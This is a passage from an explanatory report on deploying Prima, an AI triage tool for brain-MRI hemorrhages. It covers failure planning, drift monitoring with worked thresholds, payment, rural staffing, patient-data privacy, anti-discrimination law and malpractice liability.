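Users need to know which patients and scans the product covers, how often it misses a hemorrhage, and how many of its alerts are false at their own hospital. The College recommends documented training before installation and more training after each new version or change of use. It also warns against using triage software for diagnosis. Radiologists would have to learn that a scan without an alert may still be abnormal.

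The software will also sometimes fail. The College recommends a written plan for working without AI when this happens, including who tells the staff and how. For a worklist tool, the plan can be as simple as restoring the old order and telling radiologists that the AI has not checked any scans since a certain time.

A failure that nobody notices is more dangerous than an obvious one. If the connection breaks on a Friday night, radiologists might spend the weekend assuming that unflagged scans can wait. Sending a stored scan with a known hemorrhage through the system every morning would take very little effort and reveal most such failures.

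### Monitoring after installation

A product can get worse without any change to its code. A scanner upgrade may alter the images, the department may adopt a new protocol, or the hospital may start to receive sicker patients. This decline in performance is called drift.

The College's registry, Assess-AI, helps hospitals detect it. Participating sites remove patients' identities and send in each study's AI results, radiology report and technical details. A language model extracts the radiologist's finding from each report, and the registry calculates how often it matches the AI result. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) recommends reviewing the results monthly and setting thresholds that trigger a closer look. In its example, a scanner software upgrade lowers agreement, which a hospital could find by filtering the results by scanner and software version.

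Suppose the academic system chooses the cut-off with 95% specificity and 50% sensitivity. It does 2,400 brain MRIs a month, 48 of them with a hemorrhage. It could monitor three numbers, each with a trigger set three standard errors from its expected value.

| Monthly measure | Expected | Trigger | If the software stopped detecting hemorrhages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scans flagged | 5.9% | Below 4.5% or above 7.3% | 4.9% |
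| Agreement with radiology reports | 94.1% | Below 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Reported hemorrhages that the software flagged | 24 of 48 | 13 or fewer | 0 |

The last column assumes that the software has become useless but keeps raising the same number of false alarms. Neither the share of scans flagged nor the overall agreement would reach its trigger. When a condition is rare, nearly all the agreement comes from scans without it. The academic system therefore needs the third measure, and 13 or fewer flagged hemorrhages would be a good reason to suspend the alerts until someone finds the cause. The College advises deciding in advance who has the authority to suspend them.

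Comparing the AI with radiology reports can also mislead the hospital. If radiologists begin to trust the alerts too much, their reports will match the AI more often even as care gets worse. It would help the hospital detect this if a second radiologist occasionally read a sample of scans without seeing the AI result.

The rural hospital would see only about one hemorrhage a month, so it should review each missed one. It would expect three or four alerts a month. If the software works normally, the chance of two months without an alert is less than one in a thousand, so the hospital should check the connection if that happens.

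Assess-AI would offer limited help with the full version of Prima. The registry covers 12 uses, including hemorrhage, blocked large arteries and obstructive hydrocephalus, but leaves out most of Prima's 52 diagnoses. Its hemorrhage results probably come mostly from CT products, so the national average may be a poor benchmark for MRI. Participation was also low at first, with four health systems fully live when Radiology Business reported on the registry.

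Monitoring takes staff time, and some hospitals postpone it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that ten participants were not monitoring their AI, many because their projects were still at an early stage. The others commonly compared AI results with reports by hand. The study also suggests using regional networks to support small hospitals.

### Who pays

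Insurers would probably not pay a hospital extra for using Prima. Medicare pays for most hospital stays with a fixed sum per admission, whatever software the hospital uses. It sometimes adds a temporary payment for new technology. From October 2020, for example, it paid up to $1,040 extra per eligible patient for Viz.ai's stroke-alert software. For outpatients, Medicare usually includes such software in the payment for the scan.

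The closest billing codes for brain MRI, 0865T and 0866T, date from January 2024. They cover software that measures lesions and compares them with an earlier scan. Prima can't make that comparison, so it would probably not qualify, although a product based on Neuro-VL might. Both codes are temporary and meant mainly for tracking new services. Medicare doesn't have to pay for services billed under them, and private insurers set their own rules.

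These rules change often. JD Supra's *HHS Asks the Public* predicts that federal action will focus partly on matching payment more closely to AI's demonstrated value.

Hospitals rarely publish what they spend on imaging AI, but cost matters to them. In a survey of 93 imaging sites reported by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), cost was the leading barrier, named by 29%. In the 2022 survey by The Pew Charitable Trusts, hospitals most often cited high costs and the need for a return on investment.

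A fixed price would cost a small hospital much more per scan. If a subscription cost $60,000 a year (an invented figure), the academic system would pay about $2 per brain MRI and the rural hospital about $82. A manufacturer could charge per scan instead, but each site would still have to pay for its own connections, testing and monitoring.

The source of any financial return is also unclear. Prima doesn't write reports, so it would save radiologists little time. Earlier treatment is good for patients but may not bring the hospital any money. A large center might gain if alerts led other hospitals to transfer more patients to it, but a rural hospital would lose the patients it transferred.

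### Could rural hospitals afford and staff it?

Some hospitals could afford the subscription. Medicare pays critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, based on their costs instead of a fixed sum per stay. If Medicare patients accounted for half of the relevant costs, Medicare might cover about half of the subscription. Richwine and colleagues also mention the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible source of help with AI.

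Staffing looks like the bigger problem. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, wrote in February 2026 that many small hospitals lack the governance, legal and technical expertise to assess vendors' claims or negotiate complex contracts. A hospital with two brain MRIs a day could hardly justify doing everything itself, but the College allows one person to fill several roles and accepts help from a health system, a vendor or a regional group.

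A hospital's use of predictive AI also seems to depend more on whether it belongs to a health system than on its location. Chang and colleagues found that 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones. The gap was much wider between independent hospitals (37%) and those in health systems (86%).

After Richwine and colleagues adjusted the 2025 data for other differences between hospitals, such as size and finances, rural and urban hospitals were about equally likely to use predictive AI. Members of health systems were 24 percentage points more likely to use it than independent hospitals, and the most profitable fifth of hospitals were 13 points more likely than the rest. These figures cover all predictive AI, so the pattern for imaging may differ somewhat.

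Many rural hospitals are choosing simpler tools for now. *3 ways rural hospitals are using AI to boost access*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes software that helps with documentation, scheduling and care coordination. This choice seems sensible because a mistake in a draft note or a schedule is usually easier to notice and correct than a missed hemorrhage.

The Prima team's argument about rural patients may therefore apply best to hospitals that belong to a system or already send their scans to one. The system could install the software once, test it on scans from all its sites and have its own radiologists answer the alerts. An independent rural hospital would benefit least from Prima unless a teleradiology company offered the same service.

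### Patient data and outside models

If a hospital sends identifiable patient data to an outside company, HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, requires a contract called a business associate agreement. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend sending only the data the task needs, encrypting them, and reserving the right to audit the company. They also recommend stating in the contract what the company may do with the data. A hospital should decide, for example, whether the company may train new models on the hospital's scans.

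Running the image-only version of Prima locally would avoid most of these problems. The version that also uses the patient's history would send text from it to OpenAI. Removing the name from that text may not be enough, because an unusual illness combined with an age and a date can identify someone in a small town. Head MRIs need similar care if they leave the hospital, since software can reconstruct a recognizable face from them.

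A local installation still needs protection. The College recommends limiting access to approved users and devices and logging the data the software reads. The academic system probably has a security team that can do this, but the rural hospital may depend on its vendor.

### Discrimination and state law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule explicitly applied this ban to software that supports decisions about patient care. From May 2025, hospitals had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these traits as inputs and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

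The image-only version of Prima doesn't take a patient's race or sex as an input. The version that also reads the clinical history might, because a typical history begins with something like "73-year-old man". Either version could work less well for some groups, so the hospital should compare sensitivity between groups. Even the academic system would struggle to do this precisely. If 15% of its 584 hemorrhages a year were in Black patients, a year of data would let it estimate a sensitivity of 90% for them only to within about six percentage points.

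State laws add other duties. Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and review the records it creates. The College notes that some states may also require the radiologist to report the AI's output. A health system that operates in several states, or a teleradiology company that reads for them, would need to check each state's law.

### Who is liable for a mistake

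The College holds that the practice and the physicians who use the AI remain responsible for the care they give. It also cautions that its practice parameter does not set a legal standard. In a malpractice case, the main question is usually whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and following or rejecting an AI result doesn't settle that.

If a radiologist dismisses the software's hemorrhage alert and the patient turns out to have been bleeding, the alert would probably help the patient's lawyer, who could argue that the radiologist had a warning. Evidence that most of the hospital's alerts are false could help the defense. At the cut-off with 95% specificity, more than four in five alerts would be false.

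If a radiologist accepts a false alert and the patient has an unnecessary procedure, having relied on the software is a weak defense, because the radiologist is supposed to check its alerts. The patient might also sue the manufacturer, especially if the product performed worse than its labeling claimed.

If both the software and the radiologist miss a hemorrhage, the radiologist's legal position may be much the same as without AI. The hospital's could be worse if the software had moved the scan to the back of the queue. A lawyer might then ask whether the hospital had tested the software and knew how many hemorrhages it missed.

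Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would follow up doubtful AI findings for fear of being sued. If many did the same, Prima's false alarms would add to the demand for scans that the model is supposed to relieve.

The College recommends logging when radiologists accept or reject an AI result. Coombs and colleagues argue that thorough records of testing, monitoring and corrections show that an organization took reasonable care. But the same records can show that a hospital knew about a problem and did nothing. A hospital that hides most of Prima's 52 scores from radiologists should decide whether to store the hidden scores, since a high score that nobody saw could later become evidence.
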